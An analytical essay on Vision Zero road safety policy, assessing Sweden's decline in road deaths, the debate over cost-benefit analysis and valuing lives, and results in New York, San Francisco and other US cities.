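In the ten years from 2015, a period with no change of definition, deaths fell by 22% in Sweden and by 20% in the EU. They fell by more than 40% in each of Poland, Lithuania and Belgium. Poland and Lithuania started from much higher rates, where cheap and familiar measures can still save many lives. Belgium's rate in 2015 was 68 deaths per million, also well above Sweden's 27. Sweden's roughly average fall is a better result than it looks, because further progress is harder from a low starting rate.

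### How much of the fall came from the goal

Sweden was already one of the safest countries in Europe when it adopted Vision Zero. Its road death rate in 1997 was the lowest in the table, just below Great Britain's. Its current position is therefore little evidence of the goal's effect, which has to be judged by the change since 1997.

Swedish road deaths appear to have fallen at much the same rate before 1997 as after. About 1,300 people died on Swedish roads in 1970, and deaths fell by roughly 3% a year from then until 1997. From 1997 to 2025 they fell by 3.4% a year, or by about 3.1% if suicides, an estimated 10% of the deaths, are removed from the 1997 figure. Denmark's deaths fell at a similar pace before it had a zero goal. A defender of Vision Zero can reply that the easy gains, such as compulsory seat belts, came early, and that progress would have slowed without a new strategy. This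 is plausible, but Swedish figures alone can't test it.

Great Britain is the most useful comparison, because it started from almost the same death rate and has never had a national zero goal. Its new strategy, from 2026, aims for a 65% cut in deaths and serious injuries by 2035. If Sweden's death rate had fallen since 1997 only as fast as Britain's, about 233 people would have died on Swedish roads in 2025, instead of 203. But this difference of 30 deaths shrinks to between 7 and 18 when suicides are taken out of the Swedish figure for 1997, and chance could account for that.

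The comparison with Britain offers weak evidence in Sweden's favour. The two countries' road death rates fell almost in parallel until 2010. From 2010 to 2019, when the British government set no numerical national targets for reducing casualties, Sweden's rate fell by about a quarter and Britain's by only about a tenth. Sustained attention may have helped Sweden keep reducing deaths after the easier gains had run out. The zero goal and the dated interim targets are both ways to sustain that attention.

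Among the remaining countries, zero goals don't consistently go with larger falls in death rates either. Norway and Denmark adopted zero goals soon after Sweden, and their rates have fallen further than Sweden's. Finland adopted one too, but its rate has fallen less than Britain's. The Netherlands had the smallest fall and adopted its goal last, but this is weak evidence for Vision Zero because the country has redesigned roads around human error since the 1990s under its own programme, Sustainable Safety. Between 2000 and 2007, when Sweden was spending heavily on median barriers, deaths fell by about 20% in Sweden and by 32% in the Netherlands.

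Dutch progress stopped later. Statistics Netherlands counted 543 deaths in passenger cars in 2000, 246 in 2010 and 228 in 2025. Over the same years, cyclist deaths fell from 233 to 162, then rose to 281. In both countries, deaths in cars have fallen a great deal, but cyclist deaths have fallen little or not at all in the past fifteen years. The Netherlands has far more cyclists, so this lack of progress affects its total more.

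### Recession, cars and barriers

The steepest part of the Swedish fall coincided with the financial crisis. Between 2007 and 2010 deaths dropped from 471 to 266, or to about 294 if suicides are included, which makes the fall 38%. Over the same three years deaths fell 37% in Great Britain, from nearly 3,000 to 1,850, and 19% in the Netherlands. Recessions usually reduce lorry traffic and driving by young people, who have a high risk of crashing. Vision Zero is a poor explanation for the Swedish fall, since deaths fell about as steeply in Great Britain, which had no zero goal. But the recession can't be the whole explanation either, because deaths did not return to their old level when the economy recovered.

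Cars have become much safer in every country. According to Mörk, Anders Kullgren of the Swedish insurer Folksam told the meeting in May 2026 that better crash protection has cut the risk of death by 85% since the 1980s. That estimate excludes crashes that electronic stability control or automatic braking prevents. Old cars stay on the road for many years, so the benefit arrives gradually and continues even when a government does nothing new. This would explain why deaths in cars fell in countries with different policies.

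Sweden had 338 fewer road deaths in 2025 than in 1997. Between 28 and 54 of these reflect the exclusion of suicides. Tingvall estimates that 2+1 roads save about 40 lives a year, which would be 12% of the fall. The remaining 250 or so reflect safer cars, seat belts, lower speeds, roundabouts, better emergency care and everything else. This breakdown is rough, partly because the causes overlap. For example, a belted driver in a modern car survives many crashes that a barrier would have prevented. Trafikverket credits better roads and safer cars for the long decline in deaths among car occupants, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

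The 2+1 roads are the part of this account most clearly linked to the zero goal. If the estimate of 40 lives saved a year is right, that is more than the whole difference between Sweden and Great Britain. Britain must then have saved a similar number by other means, or Sweden must have done worse in other areas.

### Why a clean test is difficult

Economists often estimate a policy's effect with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several countries that did not adopt the policy. They choose the weights so that the average matches the adopting country's figures for the years before adoption. The difference between the two afterwards is the estimated effect. For Sweden, the average would have to match the country's road deaths from, say, 1970 to 1997.

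The best candidates for the mixture are Norway, Denmark and Finland, which have similar climates, incomes and traffic, but all three adopted zero goals within about four years of Sweden. Great Britain and the Netherlands would therefore need much of the weight in the mixture, though the Netherlands had a programme much like Vision Zero under another name. In 2011 the EU set a goal of almost no road deaths by 2050, so hardly any country in western Europe can show what would have happened without the idea after 2011. The researcher would also have to correct for Sweden's 2010 change of definition, which would otherwise look like an effect of the policy.

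Sweden's influence on other countries creates a bias in the opposite direction. Trafikverket works through Euro NCAP with nine other European countries to push carmakers to exceed legal requirements. British drivers whose cars gained seat-belt reminders this way benefited from Swedish policy, and because British deaths then fell too, the difference between the two countries understates the policy's effect. How much of that effect to credit to Vision Zero is uncertain, because safety ratings might have developed in much the same way without Sweden's zero goal.

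Sweden's goal has stayed the same since 1997, but road deaths rose for three years, halved over the next ten and have been almost level since 2019. The goal alone can't explain these changes. The initial rise came before most of the money for barriers, and the recent plateau has coincided with shortfalls in separated roads and in compliance with speed limits.

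## The dispute over cost-benefit analysis and the value of a life

Sweden could reduce its road deaths further by putting barriers on more of its fast roads and lowering the speed limits on the others. But barriers cost money, and lower speeds make journeys longer. Economists and the founders of Vision Zero disagree about how much money or time a country should give up to prevent one more death.

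### What the ban on trading lives allows

Tingvall and Haworth proposed two ethical rules for system designers: that life and health "can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society", and that designers must act after every death or serious injury to prevent a similar one. Safety therefore comes before everything else the road system provides, except environmental effects on health.

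In 1997, Tingvall attached a condition to the ban on exchanging lives for other benefits. Under this condition, society must always take an opportunity to save lives through a new road, car design or regulation, unless a more cost-effective measure would give the same safety. Nobody has proposed applying the ban literally, which would mean closing the roads, since any traffic will eventually kill someone.

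Tingvall's condition lets a road authority compare measures by their cost for each death prevented, which economists call cost-effectiveness analysis. If a stretch of barrier and a speed camera would each prevent one death in ten years, and the camera costs half as much, the authority should choose the camera. The condition does not allow the authority to put a money value on the death and weigh it against travel time, as cost-benefit analysis does. The drawback is that ranking measures this way gives the authority no point at which to stop before reaching zero deaths, though any real budget runs out sooner. A cost-benefit analyst stops when the next death would cost more to prevent than the value of a statistical life.

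Defenders of Vision Zero reply that they accept trade-offs, but only as temporary compromises. They say Vision Zero treats road deaths the way governments treat manslaughter. A government aims for no manslaughter, without calculating an optimal number of killings, and compromises afterwards, when it decides how many police officers it can afford. For unemployment, by contrast, it compromises when setting the goal, by choosing a target rate that fits its other economic goals.

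This reply rules out the literal reading, but it also makes the rule much harder to distinguish from ordinary economics. An authority that stops building because it has run out of money may have built exactly the same roads as one that has reached a calculated optimum. The difference can appear only later, in whether the authority revisits its compromise when barriers become cheaper or cars improve. After nearly thirty years, Sweden's compromises on speed limits no longer look very temporary. Tingvall also seems dissatisfied, since his memoir lists trade-offs, amateurism and populism as things to eradicate from road safety.

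### Two invented budgets

Suppose a road authority can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. One would cut yearly deaths on gravel roads from 4 to 0, and the other would cut yearly deaths on main roads from 50 to 40. The gravel-road programme would leave 50 deaths a year across both types of road, while the main-road programme would leave 44.

An economist who counts deaths would choose the main roads, where the money prevents ten deaths instead of the four it would prevent on gravel roads. A follower of Vision Zero should do the same, because the goal covers the whole country and 44 deaths is closer to zero than 50. The goal leads to the wrong choice only if someone applies it to each type of road separately, for example by rewarding regional managers for every category that reaches zero. Managers would then be rewarded for the gravel-road programme but not for the main-road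 programme, which prevents six more deaths. Zero-risk bias would lead people to the same mistake.

Fairness might still favour the gravel roads, because if main roads carry 25 times as much traffic, each kilometre driven on gravel is twice as dangerous. Elvebakk (2005), in *Ethics and road safety policy*, points out that Vision Zero tends to neglect people who use such roads, because an authority that wants fewer deaths in total will spend its money where there is more traffic. The higher risk these people face is a sound reason to help them, but it is unrelated to the goal of reaching zero deaths.

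Economists and followers of Vision Zero disagree about when to stop adding safety measures. Suppose that when n deaths are expected each year, preventing one more costs 1,000/n million kronor, so the cost rises as the cheaper measures are used up. It is 10 million when 100 deaths remain, 50 million when 20 remain and 200 million when 5 remain. If the authority values a life at 50 million, it should stop at n = 20 according to cost-benefit analysis.

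Because n is an expected number, it need not be whole. The cost of going from 20 deaths down to some lower number x is the area under the cost curve between them:

∫ (1,000/n) dn, from x to 20, = 1,000 × ln(20/x)

| Expected deaths cut from 20 to | Total cost (million kronor) | Average cost per death prevented (million kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 693 | 69 |
| 5 | 1,386 | 92 |
| 1 | 2,996 | 158 |
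| 0.1 | 5,298 | 266 |

Each further halving of road deaths costs another 693 million kronor, so no finite amount of spending would reduce them to zero. Going from 20 deaths to 5 takes two halvings and costs 1,386 million kronor. If hospitals can still prevent deaths for 50 million kronor each, the same money would have prevented about 28 deaths there, instead of 15 on the roads.

The calculation assumes that the cost curve stays where it is. If new technology halves every cost, to 500/n, the economist's stopping point falls from 20 deaths to 10. Defenders of zero can argue that their goal encourages people to look for such technology, while an authority that believes it has reached the optimum has less reason to look. The shape of the curve also matters, because for some kinds of death the cost of getting very close to zero is finite. A barrier, for example, makes head-on crashes nearly impossible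 at a known price per kilometre.

### Elvik's argument that safety can cost lives

Spending on safety can leave a country poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. In *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999), Rune Elvik of the Institute of Transport Economics in Oslo used this connection to argue that Vision Zero might cause more deaths than it prevented. Elvik designed a hypothetical programme that would cut Norwegian road deaths from about 300 a year to about 90. Elvik then estimated, from Norwegian data on income and mortality, that one extra person dies for every 25 to 317 million kroner of lost income. At the 25 million figure, the programme would prevent 210 road deaths a year and cause about 1,355 deaths elsewhere, a net increase of 1,145.

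These figures imply a loss of about 34 billion kroner a year (1,355 × 25 million). At the other end of Elvik's range, with one death per 317 million kroner lost, the same loss would cause only 107 deaths, and the programme would save a net 103 lives. Below about 161 million kroner per death, which is well inside the range, the programme would cause more deaths than it prevents. Elvik therefore concluded only that one cannot rule out that a massive effort to eliminate traffic deaths would increase deaths overall.

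Defenders of Vision Zero reject any conversion of money into deaths. They argue that the cost of a safety rule is not a loss to the whole economy, because it is also income for the firms that make barriers or seat-belt reminders. They add that people in rich countries live longer for complicated and partly unknown reasons, including how equally incomes are distributed. Elvik acknowledged that no study of income and mortality fully met the usual criteria for causation, though he thought the evidence as a whole pointed to a causal link.

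The objection about unknown causes discredits the figure of 1,355. The objection about barrier makers is weaker, because the steel and labour that go into a barrier are no longer available for anything else. A simpler version of Elvik's argument also holds without any conversion. The programme would lose 161 million kroner for each road death it prevented, and if a hospital could prevent a death for less, the money would do more good there. But the hospital might not receive the money, because a government that saves on barriers may use it for faster roads or lower taxes.

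Norway has since come close to the programme's result. In 2025 it had 19 road deaths per million inhabitants, or a little over 100 in total. Much of the fall in deaths probably came from safer cars. A reduction that looked ruinously expensive with 1999 technology became cheaper over the next 25 years.

Elvik also had a more philosophical objection. If the aim of eliminating traffic deaths rests on a general principle of minimising mortality, that principle also justifies a "survival lottery", in which the state kills healthy people chosen at random so that their organs can save several others. This is a good argument against minimising deaths by any means, but Vision Zero doesn't depend on that principle. Someone can believe both that road authorities must not build roads that kill people and that the state must not kill people for their organs.

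### What efficient priorities could have achieved

A more practical complaint is that Norway and Sweden were spending their safety money badly. Elvik (2003), in *How would setting policy priorities according to cost-benefit analyses affect the provision*, estimated that a strict cost-benefit policy could prevent 50 to 60% of road deaths in both countries over the ten years to 2011, while existing policies would prevent only 10 to 15%. The cost-benefit policy would not need a larger budget, provided the governments stopped using inefficient measures.

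*The economics of road safety* (Elvik, 2008) gives forecasts from analyses made in 1999 and 2000, in which the possible gains are somewhat smaller. The forecasts include one for a strategy built on the key elements of Vision Zero and one for using every safety measure regardless of cost.

| Road deaths expected in 2012 | Norway | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Existing policy continues | 338 | 528 |
| Only measures whose benefits exceed their costs | 189 | 316 |
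| Vision Zero strategy | 154 | 230 |
| Every measure, regardless of cost | 124 | 180 |

In Sweden, moving from existing policy to cost-benefit analysis would have prevented 212 deaths a year, while the choice between cost-benefit analysis and Vision Zero affected 86. The corresponding figures for Norway are 149 and 35. Under either approach, both countries would have provided much more safety than they did, so the choice between the two mattered less than adopting one of them.

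Blaming the zero goal for the waste Elvik found would be unfair. The causes he names include national governments' lack of power over vehicle standards, which the European Union sets, and measures that benefit society but not the road users who must pay for them. Governments also put other aims first, especially regional development. The analyses also came too early to judge Vision Zero, because Norway had barely adopted it and most of Sweden's money for median barriers had yet to arrive.

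Sweden's later road deaths don't settle which doctrine was better. With suicides included, as in the forecasts' base years, deaths were below the cost-benefit forecast by 2010, two years early, but the recession and safer cars had helped. The forecast for a Vision Zero strategy was harder to reach. Even in 2025, the count from Trafikanalys comes to about 231 deaths with suicides included.

Elvik's three analyses for Norway also show how the economic optimum changes over time. The 1984 analysis found that the most efficient policy would leave 350 deaths in 1993, the 1999 analysis found 189 for 2012, and the 2007 analysis found 138 for 2020. As new measures became available, the share of deaths that Norway could prevent at a net benefit to society rose from 33% in 1984 to 52% in 2007. Vehicle technology contributed little in the first analysis and by far the most in the last. An authority that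 had treated 350 deaths as the right number and stopped looking for improvements would have been wrong within a few years, though Elvik never recommended this and a careful economist would repeat the calculation.

### Accepting risk for mobility and freedom

Some critics would object to Vision Zero even if it were cheap. Richard Allsop, a British professor of transport studies, argued in 2005 that people expect to be largely free to lead their everyday lives, and that roads are part of those lives. They accept some danger in return for work, goods and a fuller life, and he saw nothing wrong in principle with a road system that reflects this. In *Vision Zero is flawed, but we should harness its spirit* (2016), Allsop also raises a practical concern that talk of eliminating deaths may distract people from threats to the progress they are already making.

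Elvebakk argues that a society can let hundreds of people die on its roads without acting unethically. In 2003, 502 people in Norway killed themselves and 280 died in traffic. Others die skiing, fishing or swimming, and few Norwegians want the state to regulate these activities. Defenders of Vision Zero prefer to compare roads with railways and airlines, but those are closed systems run by professionals, while most road users are private individuals with their own purposes. If the state treated roads like airlines, it would take on more responsibility and power, and road users would lose some freedom. Elvebakk regards this as a political choice, which the number of deaths alone cannot justify.

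Elvebakk also considers the claim that any target above zero amounts to permitting deaths. The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, distinguishes between what people intend and what they only foresee. A government that builds a fair and useful road system intends transport, even if it knows that several hundred people will die. This distinction is a fair answer to the charge that the government intends the deaths. But the usual form of the doctrine also requires the good to be proportionate to the foreseen harm, so the government still has to ask whether the speed is worth the deaths.

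Defenders of Vision Zero reply that most people who die on the roads never wanted to take a risk and had no other way to travel. Even thrill-seekers don't want the danger itself, since a bungee jumper would choose a safer cord if the jump were otherwise the same. The Road Danger Reduction Forum's *Vision Zero – what's wrong with Richard Allsopp's critique of it* (2016) adds that drivers impose danger on everyone else, while people who walk or cycle impose far less.

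The point about danger to others is the strongest of these. A child on the pavement gains nothing from a driver's hurry, and Elvebakk allows that people who pose little risk may have a better claim to protection from it. The bungee jumper example is less convincing, because a safer cord takes nothing away from the jump, whereas a driver who slows from 90 to 70 km/h over 45 kilometres loses more than eight minutes each way. Many drivers plainly want those minutes, and they are not confused in wanting them, though they may be wrong to save the time at other people's risk.

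Defenders also deny that Vision Zero is paternalistic, arguing that speed limits and alcohol interlocks protect other people. Those measures do, but seat-belt reminders mainly protect the person wearing the belt. The reminders are only mildly paternalistic, because a driver who refuses to wear a belt can put up with the noise.

Weighing lives against travel time can lead to restrictions on drivers as severe as those under a zero target, so people who care most about freedom will not find cost-benefit analysis much better. Elvik's most efficient option for Norway in 2007 used devices that control a car's speed and recorders that store data on driving before a crash. Elvik argues that monitoring every driver's speed and seat-belt use and charging for dangerous driving would bring larger benefits, but concedes that this would violate privacy.

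### How Sweden ranks its road investments

Sweden still uses cost-benefit analysis alongside Vision Zero. Trafikverket's *Analysmetod och samhällsekonomiska kalkylvärden för transportsektorn* (2024) contains the guidelines for every cost-benefit analysis that the agency makes or commissions. The same agency's manual for calculating the effects of safety measures, *Normalvärden och förbättringsåtgärder trafiksäkerhet*, describes Vision Zero as the basis of Swedish road safety work.

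Riksdagen's *Samhällsekonomiska analyser för planering av väg- och järnvägsinvesteringar* (2026), a report for parliament's transport committee, explains how the agency ranks road and rail projects. Analysts forecast traffic, estimate how a project would change travel times, safety, the environment and running costs, and convert these effects into kronor. They usually count benefits over 60 years and discount them by 3.5% a year. At that rate, preventing a death 30 years from now counts for 36% as much as preventing one today, before any adjustment for rising incomes. The agency then ranks projects for the national plan using the ratio of net benefit to cost, together with effects it could not calculate, the distribution of gains and losses, and the government's transport goals.

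Shorter travel times make up 60 to 80% of the quantified benefits. Safety is only part of the remainder, so a project's rank usually depends more on the time it saves than on the deaths it prevents. This is close to the weighing of lives against mobility that Tingvall and Haworth wanted to end. A safety project can still rank highly if it is cheap, as adding a median barrier to an existing road often is.

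The stopping point therefore depends on the value the agency puts on a life. In 2018 the agency raised that value from 24 million to 40.5 million kronor, or about 3.9 million euros, according to The Local's *Sweden's traffic regulator increases 'value' of road safety* (2018). On the invented cost curve above, this would move the stopping point from about 42 deaths to about 25, even if technology and ethical views stayed the same. The 2018 figure is no longer current. Trafikverket's *ASEK 8.0* explains that each revision of the guidelines converts all values to a new base year, using price indices and in some cases real income growth, so today's figure is probably higher. Broberg (2026), in *ASEK 8.1*, summarises the latest revision, which made only a few changes, mostly to values for aviation, and did not change the valuation of accidents.

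A cost-benefit ranking makes a difference only if decision-makers use it. Elvik and Veisten (2005) found that European authorities had not used cost-benefit analysis extensively for road safety measures, partly because they knew too little about the measures' effects and about what it means to value them in money. Several studies have found that net benefit plays a very modest role in the choice of national road projects in Norway. Planners there consider so many criteria besides the benefit-cost ratio that their professional judgement becomes hard to distinguish from a political one.

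Supporters of cost-benefit analysis don't expect governments to follow it completely. The European Commission's *Cost benefit analysis* (2021) suggests that cost-effective measures could prevent about half of road deaths in many European countries, but accepts that governments will never be able to base road safety policy on such analyses alone. Elvik (2013), in *Paradoxes of rationality in road safety policy*, grants that some choices based on these analyses look paradoxical, and that people can defend conflicting choices as equally rational.

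## New York, San Francisco and the rise in US pedestrian deaths

American cities usually set a date for reaching zero, which Sweden's parliament had not done. San Francisco promised in 2014 to end traffic deaths by 2024, according to Axios' *San Francisco's traffic fatalities increased during pandemic* (2023). Mayor Bill de Blasio launched New York's Vision Zero programme the same year with the same deadline. Los Angeles followed in 2015, aiming for 2025. Traffic crashes killed 253 people in New York, 43 in San Francisco and about 300 in Los Angeles in 2024.

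New York and San Francisco did not reach zero within ten years, which is unsurprising because Sweden was still far from it after 27. It is harder to tell whether the goal saved lives, because American pedestrian deaths were rising steeply over the same period.

### Powers, money and street projects

An American city controls much less than the Swedish government does. It can't set vehicle standards, and it depends on state law for lower speed limits and speed cameras. New York State allowed New York City to use both. The city cut its default limit from 30 to 25 mph (40 km/h) in November 2014, and since 2024 it has lowered the limit to 20 mph in selected places. A car at 40 km/h still has 78% more kinetic energy than at 30 km/h, the highest speed that Tingvall and Haworth allowed where cars can hit pedestrians. The city also installed about 2,000 speed cameras between 2014 and 2023. California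 did not let its cities use speed cameras until it passed a law in 2023, so San Francisco and Los Angeles had none for most of the decade.

Cities have more freedom in how they build their streets. *Traffic Deaths Reach All-time Low* (2026), a release from New York's transportation department, lists more than 100 miles of protected bike lanes and nearly 2 million square feet of pedestrian space under the current streets plan alone. San Francisco closed part of Market Street to private cars in 2020 and mapped a "High Injury Network", the streets where severe crashes cluster. But 24 of the city's 43 traffic deaths in 2024 happened on other streets, so even a perfect rebuild of the network would not have prevented those.

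Los Angeles allocated more than $334 million to road safety over about nine years (Los Angeles City Administrative Officer, 2025), which is roughly $10 per resident per year. At the federal value of $14.2 million per statistical life, preventing 24 deaths would justify the cost.

### Yearly deaths in New York and San Francisco

The San Francisco figures below come from the San Francisco Department of Public Health's *Vision Zero Traffic Fatalities* (2025) and, for 2025, from *Traffic Deaths in San Francisco Fell in 2025* (2026) by the advocacy group Walk SF. New York's totals for 2018, 2024 and 2025 are exact. Its other totals are rounded to the nearest ten because the city has revised them.

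| | New York, all deaths | San Francisco, all deaths | San Francisco, pedestrians | San Francisco, cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 300 | 34 | 21 | 4 |
| 2014 | 260 | 31 | 21 | 3 |
| 2015 | 230 | 31 | 20 | 4 |
| 2016 | 230 | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 2017 | 220 | 20 | 14 | 2 |
| 2018 | 206 | 23 | 15 | 3 |
| 2019 | 220 | 29 | 17 | 1 |
| 2020 | 240 | 30 | 12 | 2 |
| 2021 | 270 | 27 | 13 | 2 |
| 2022 | 260 | 39 | 20 | 1 |
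| 2023 | 260 | 26 | 18 | 0 |
| 2024 | 253 | 43 | 24 | 3 |
| 2025 | 205 | 25 | 16 | – |

New York's road deaths were falling long before the city adopted Vision Zero. They fell from about 700 in 1990 to an average of 275 a year in 2008–2012, or by nearly 5% a year. From then to 2025 they fell by about 2% a year. The city reports a fall of 31% because it measures from 2013, a year with unusually many deaths. The fall from the 2008–2012 average is 25%.

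The slower decline doesn't mean that Vision Zero failed in New York. The city's deaths fell by nearly a third between 2013 and 2018, while pedestrian deaths nationwide rose by about a third. A drop from 275 a year to 206 is also far too large to be due to chance.

New York's progress stopped after 2018. Traffic deaths climbed to about 270 in 2021, stayed near 260 for two years and then fell to a record low in 2025, one death below the 2018 total. The fall in 2025 was mostly among people in motor vehicles (down 40%) and on motorcycles (down 32%). Pedestrian deaths fell from 122 to 111, a change that could easily be due to chance.

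Pedestrian deaths in New York have fallen the most since 2013, when about 180 pedestrians died. The 2025 figure is about 40% lower. NYC DOT counted 46 pedestrian deaths in the first half of 2026, the fewest on record for those months except in 2020, when the pandemic kept people off the streets. Cyclist deaths rose from 12 in 2013 to 31 in 2023, though far more people now ride, many of them on electric bikes.

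San Francisco's traffic deaths barely changed after the pledge, averaging 30.2 a year in 2005–2013 and 30.0 in 2015–2024. Pedestrian deaths averaged 16.7 a year before and 16.9 after, and cyclist deaths 2.1 and 2.2. The later count includes some light-rail deaths that the earlier one left out, but too few to hide a large improvement. A true fall of more than about a sixth would probably have been visible in numbers this size.

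Deaths in a city the size of San Francisco vary so much from year to year that a single year's figure can be used to support almost any conclusion. Deaths fell by 38% in 2017, which the city could have taken as proof that its programme worked. The consultancy KPMG compared 2015 with 2021 and listed San Francisco among the most successful American cities. In 2024 the city had its most deaths since at least 2005, and in 2025 deaths fell by 42%. Walk SF sensibly says it is too soon to know what the 2025 figure means.

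### Protests and new plans in 2026

*Blood on the streets* (Kim, 2026) reports that at least 18 cyclists had died in New York by late August 2026, compared with 10 by the same point in 2025. Three died in hit-and-run crashes in a single week. Two advocacy groups, Families for Safe Streets and Transportation Alternatives, called a "die-in" outside City Hall, the first since 2019, and asked why Mayor Zohran Mamdani had no comprehensive safety plan. If the risk to cyclists had been the same in both years, there would still have been about a 9% chance of a rise this large. Pedestrian deaths fell from 70 to 58 over the same months. The protesters had stronger evidence in the long-term record, because annual traffic deaths in the city have stayed above 200 for more than a decade.

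Three weeks later the mayor released a new plan, the City of New York's *Vision Zero Reimagined* (2026). It restarts stalled street projects and lowers speed limits to 15 mph at up to 2,300 school sites. It aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries within a decade, which in effect moves the missed 2024 deadline to about 2036.

In *Mayor Mamdani Unveils Vision Zero Reimagined to Make Streets Safer* (2026), the NYC Mayor's Office also promises to install physical barriers that keep parked cars away from corners, or something better, at 1,000 intersections a year. Keeping cars away from corners, called daylighting, lets drivers and pedestrians see each other. New York has about 40,000 intersections, so treating all of them at this rate would take about 40 years. The city may not need to treat them all, because its transportation department doubts that daylighting works everywhere and thinks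 that removing parking can make some corners more dangerous.

The plan also concentrates on a small group of drivers. About 41% of deaths involve a driver with no valid licence, a past suspension or several convictions. The city had already tried a similar approach with a 2020 local law, which required drivers with 15 or more camera violations in a year to take a safety course or risk losing their vehicle. The city enrolled only 1,605 drivers against a target of 5,000, according to Vital City.

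San Francisco let its Vision Zero policy expire in 2024, according to KQED's *After Vision Zero, San Francisco 'overhauls' approach to tackling traffic violence*. Its replacement, the Street Safety Initiative, brings together 15 agencies under the mayor's office. The city had 100 fatal or severe crashes in the first half of 2026, compared with 96 a year earlier and 92 in 2014, according to Streetsblog SF (2026). The outlet describes this as an 8% rise, but the rise from 96 to 100 is 4%. The 8% probably refers to severe-injury crashes alone, as in ABC7 News' *Report shows severe injury collisions up 8% on SF streets in 2026* (2026).

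Either rise could be due to chance, as could the difference from 2014 if the 92 also covers half a year. So severe crashes and deaths in San Francisco are both about as common as when the city made its promise. The crash count is probably incomplete, since Walk SF says more than 500 people are severely injured each year, far more than 100 crashes in six months would suggest.

### Why more American pedestrians are dying

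About 4,100 pedestrians died on American roads in 2009, the lowest number in decades. By 2022 the number had risen by more than 80%, to about 7,500, while deaths among all other road users rose by less than 20%. Pedestrian deaths fell 4% in 2024. Total road deaths fell to 39,254 that year and to an estimated 36,640 in 2025. Part of the improvement in New York and San Francisco in 2025 may therefore reflect a national decline.

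Larger vehicles probably account for a minor part of the rise, though they are the most popular explanation for it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in a 2023 study of almost 18,000 crashes that vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches (about a metre) high were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than cars with low, sloping fronts. A tall front strikes the chest or head instead of the legs. But the economist Justin Tyndall estimated that the growth in sport utility vehicles caused only about 1,100 additional pedestrian deaths between 2000 and 2019, while over 2,000 more pedestrians died in 2019 alone than in 2009. His estimate leaves out other changes in vehicles, such as taller pickups.

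Where deaths rose is a better clue to the cause. Between 2008–2012 and 2018–2022, road deaths per person rose by 33% in the 100 largest American cities and by only 5% in the rest of the country. Within those cities, the rate rose by 48% in low-income neighbourhoods and by 10% in high-income ones. Deaths on arterials, the wide, fast roads that carry much of a city's traffic, rose by 92%. Changes in how officials classify roads may have inflated that figure, but arterials have the most deaths of any road type.

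These numbers cover everyone who died, including people in cars, but they fit the pedestrian trend because poorer residents are more likely to walk along or across an arterial road to reach a bus stop or shop. In the same cities, deaths between 6 pm and midnight rose by about two thirds. Nights have not become longer, so darkness alone can't explain the rise. Something must have made dark streets more dangerous, such as faster driving, more distraction or more people walking there.

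Speeding played a part in more than a quarter of New York's road deaths in 2020–2025, by the city's count. That share doesn't show whether speeding has increased. Many police forces have cut back on traffic stops, which could have encouraged speeding, and wide roads make it easy. A city can do little about the height of trucks, but it can narrow an arterial, light a crossing or, if the state allows it, install a camera.

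### Cities with and without a zero goal

A fair test of Vision Zero has to allow for the national rise in pedestrian deaths. *U.S. Vision Zero Cities* (Ferenchak, 2023) used federal data for 2007–2019 to compare fatal crashes before and after the pledge in 18 cities that made it between 2012 and 2016. Only New York and Chicago had statistically significant decreases, and Chicago's rate was rising again in the last four years of the data. Fatal crashes increased in 15 of the 18 cities, and the increase was significant in five. Fatal pedestrian crashes decreased significantly only in New York and increased significantly in ten cities.

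Cities did better where more people walk or use public transport, and worse where most people drive alone to work. Ferenchak also counted words in the cities' action plans. Cities whose plans mentioned pedestrians, cyclists and technology more often tended to have better results, while those whose plans stressed enforcement tended to have worse results for pedestrians. This is weak evidence about what works, because a plan's wording may have little to do with what a city builds. A larger limitation is the lack of comparison cities. A pledge could have slowed a rise without reversing it, which would look like failure in a before-and-after test.

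Federal crash records allow a rough comparison of the 100 largest US cities, 17 of which had committed to Vision Zero by 2016. The table lists New York separately because it has a third of the 17 cities' combined population.

| Yearly road deaths per 100,000 people | 2008–2012 | 2018–2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 3.4 | 2.6 | −24% |
| The 16 other early adopters | 5.9 | 7.4 | +26% |
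| The 83 large cities without an early commitment | 8.3 | 11.7 | +40% |
| Rest of the country | 12.0 | 12.6 | +5% |

Pedestrian deaths rose by 15% in the early adopters of Vision Zero combined, compared with 40% in the other large cities. Much of that difference is due to New York, and without it the adopters' increase is 26%. Deaths fell in only three of the 17 adopters (New York, Boston and San Francisco), and the falls in Boston and San Francisco were small enough that they could be chance. Two cities without a Vision Zero goal, Henderson in Nevada and Santa Clarita in California, had larger percentage falls than New York.

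The adopting cities were also denser and often richer than the rest before they adopted the goal, and dense cities have slower traffic. After an adjustment for density, income and car commuting, deaths per 100,000 people still rose less in the adopting cities, by 2.0 compared with 3.2. If the goal made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the goal helped, and it can't separate the goal's effect from the effect of whatever made these cities willing to adopt it.

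### Injury records and speed cameras in New York

The strongest evidence for New York's programme comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Dragan, in *Major Traffic Safety Reform and Road Traffic Injuries*, presents a study with Sherry Glied that uses Medicaid claims from 2009 to 2021. They counted people treated for traffic injuries in New York City and in nearby counties that had no such programme. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in the city and subtracts the change in the counties:

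effect = (city after − city before) − (counties after − counties before)

Anything that affects both places equally, such as taller vehicles or a recession, cancels out. The researchers estimated that the programme prevented 77.5 injuries a year per 100,000 people enrolled (95% confidence interval 57.6 to 97.4), a reduction of about 25%. Hospital admissions fell by about 20% and brain injuries by about 30%. The reduction for Black New Yorkers was larger, at 30–50%.

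The method assumes that injuries in the city and the suburban counties would have followed the same trend without Vision Zero. Dragan points out that New York gained a bike-share system in 2013 and large ride-hailing services around the same time, which could have changed injuries in the city independently of Vision Zero. New York State also expanded Medicaid in 2014, the year the programme began, so the mix of people enrolled may have changed differently in the city and the suburbs. Because fatal crashes are rare, the study provides much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths.

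During the pandemic, the city lost its advantage over its suburbs, and the relationship between them returned to what it was before 2014. Police wrote far fewer traffic tickets in 2020 and 2021, which Dragan considers a possible cause. If so, some of the gain depended on continued enforcement, and new street designs were not enough to preserve it. But traffic patterns also changed so much in those years that the timing alone can't show whether the drop in tickets was the cause.

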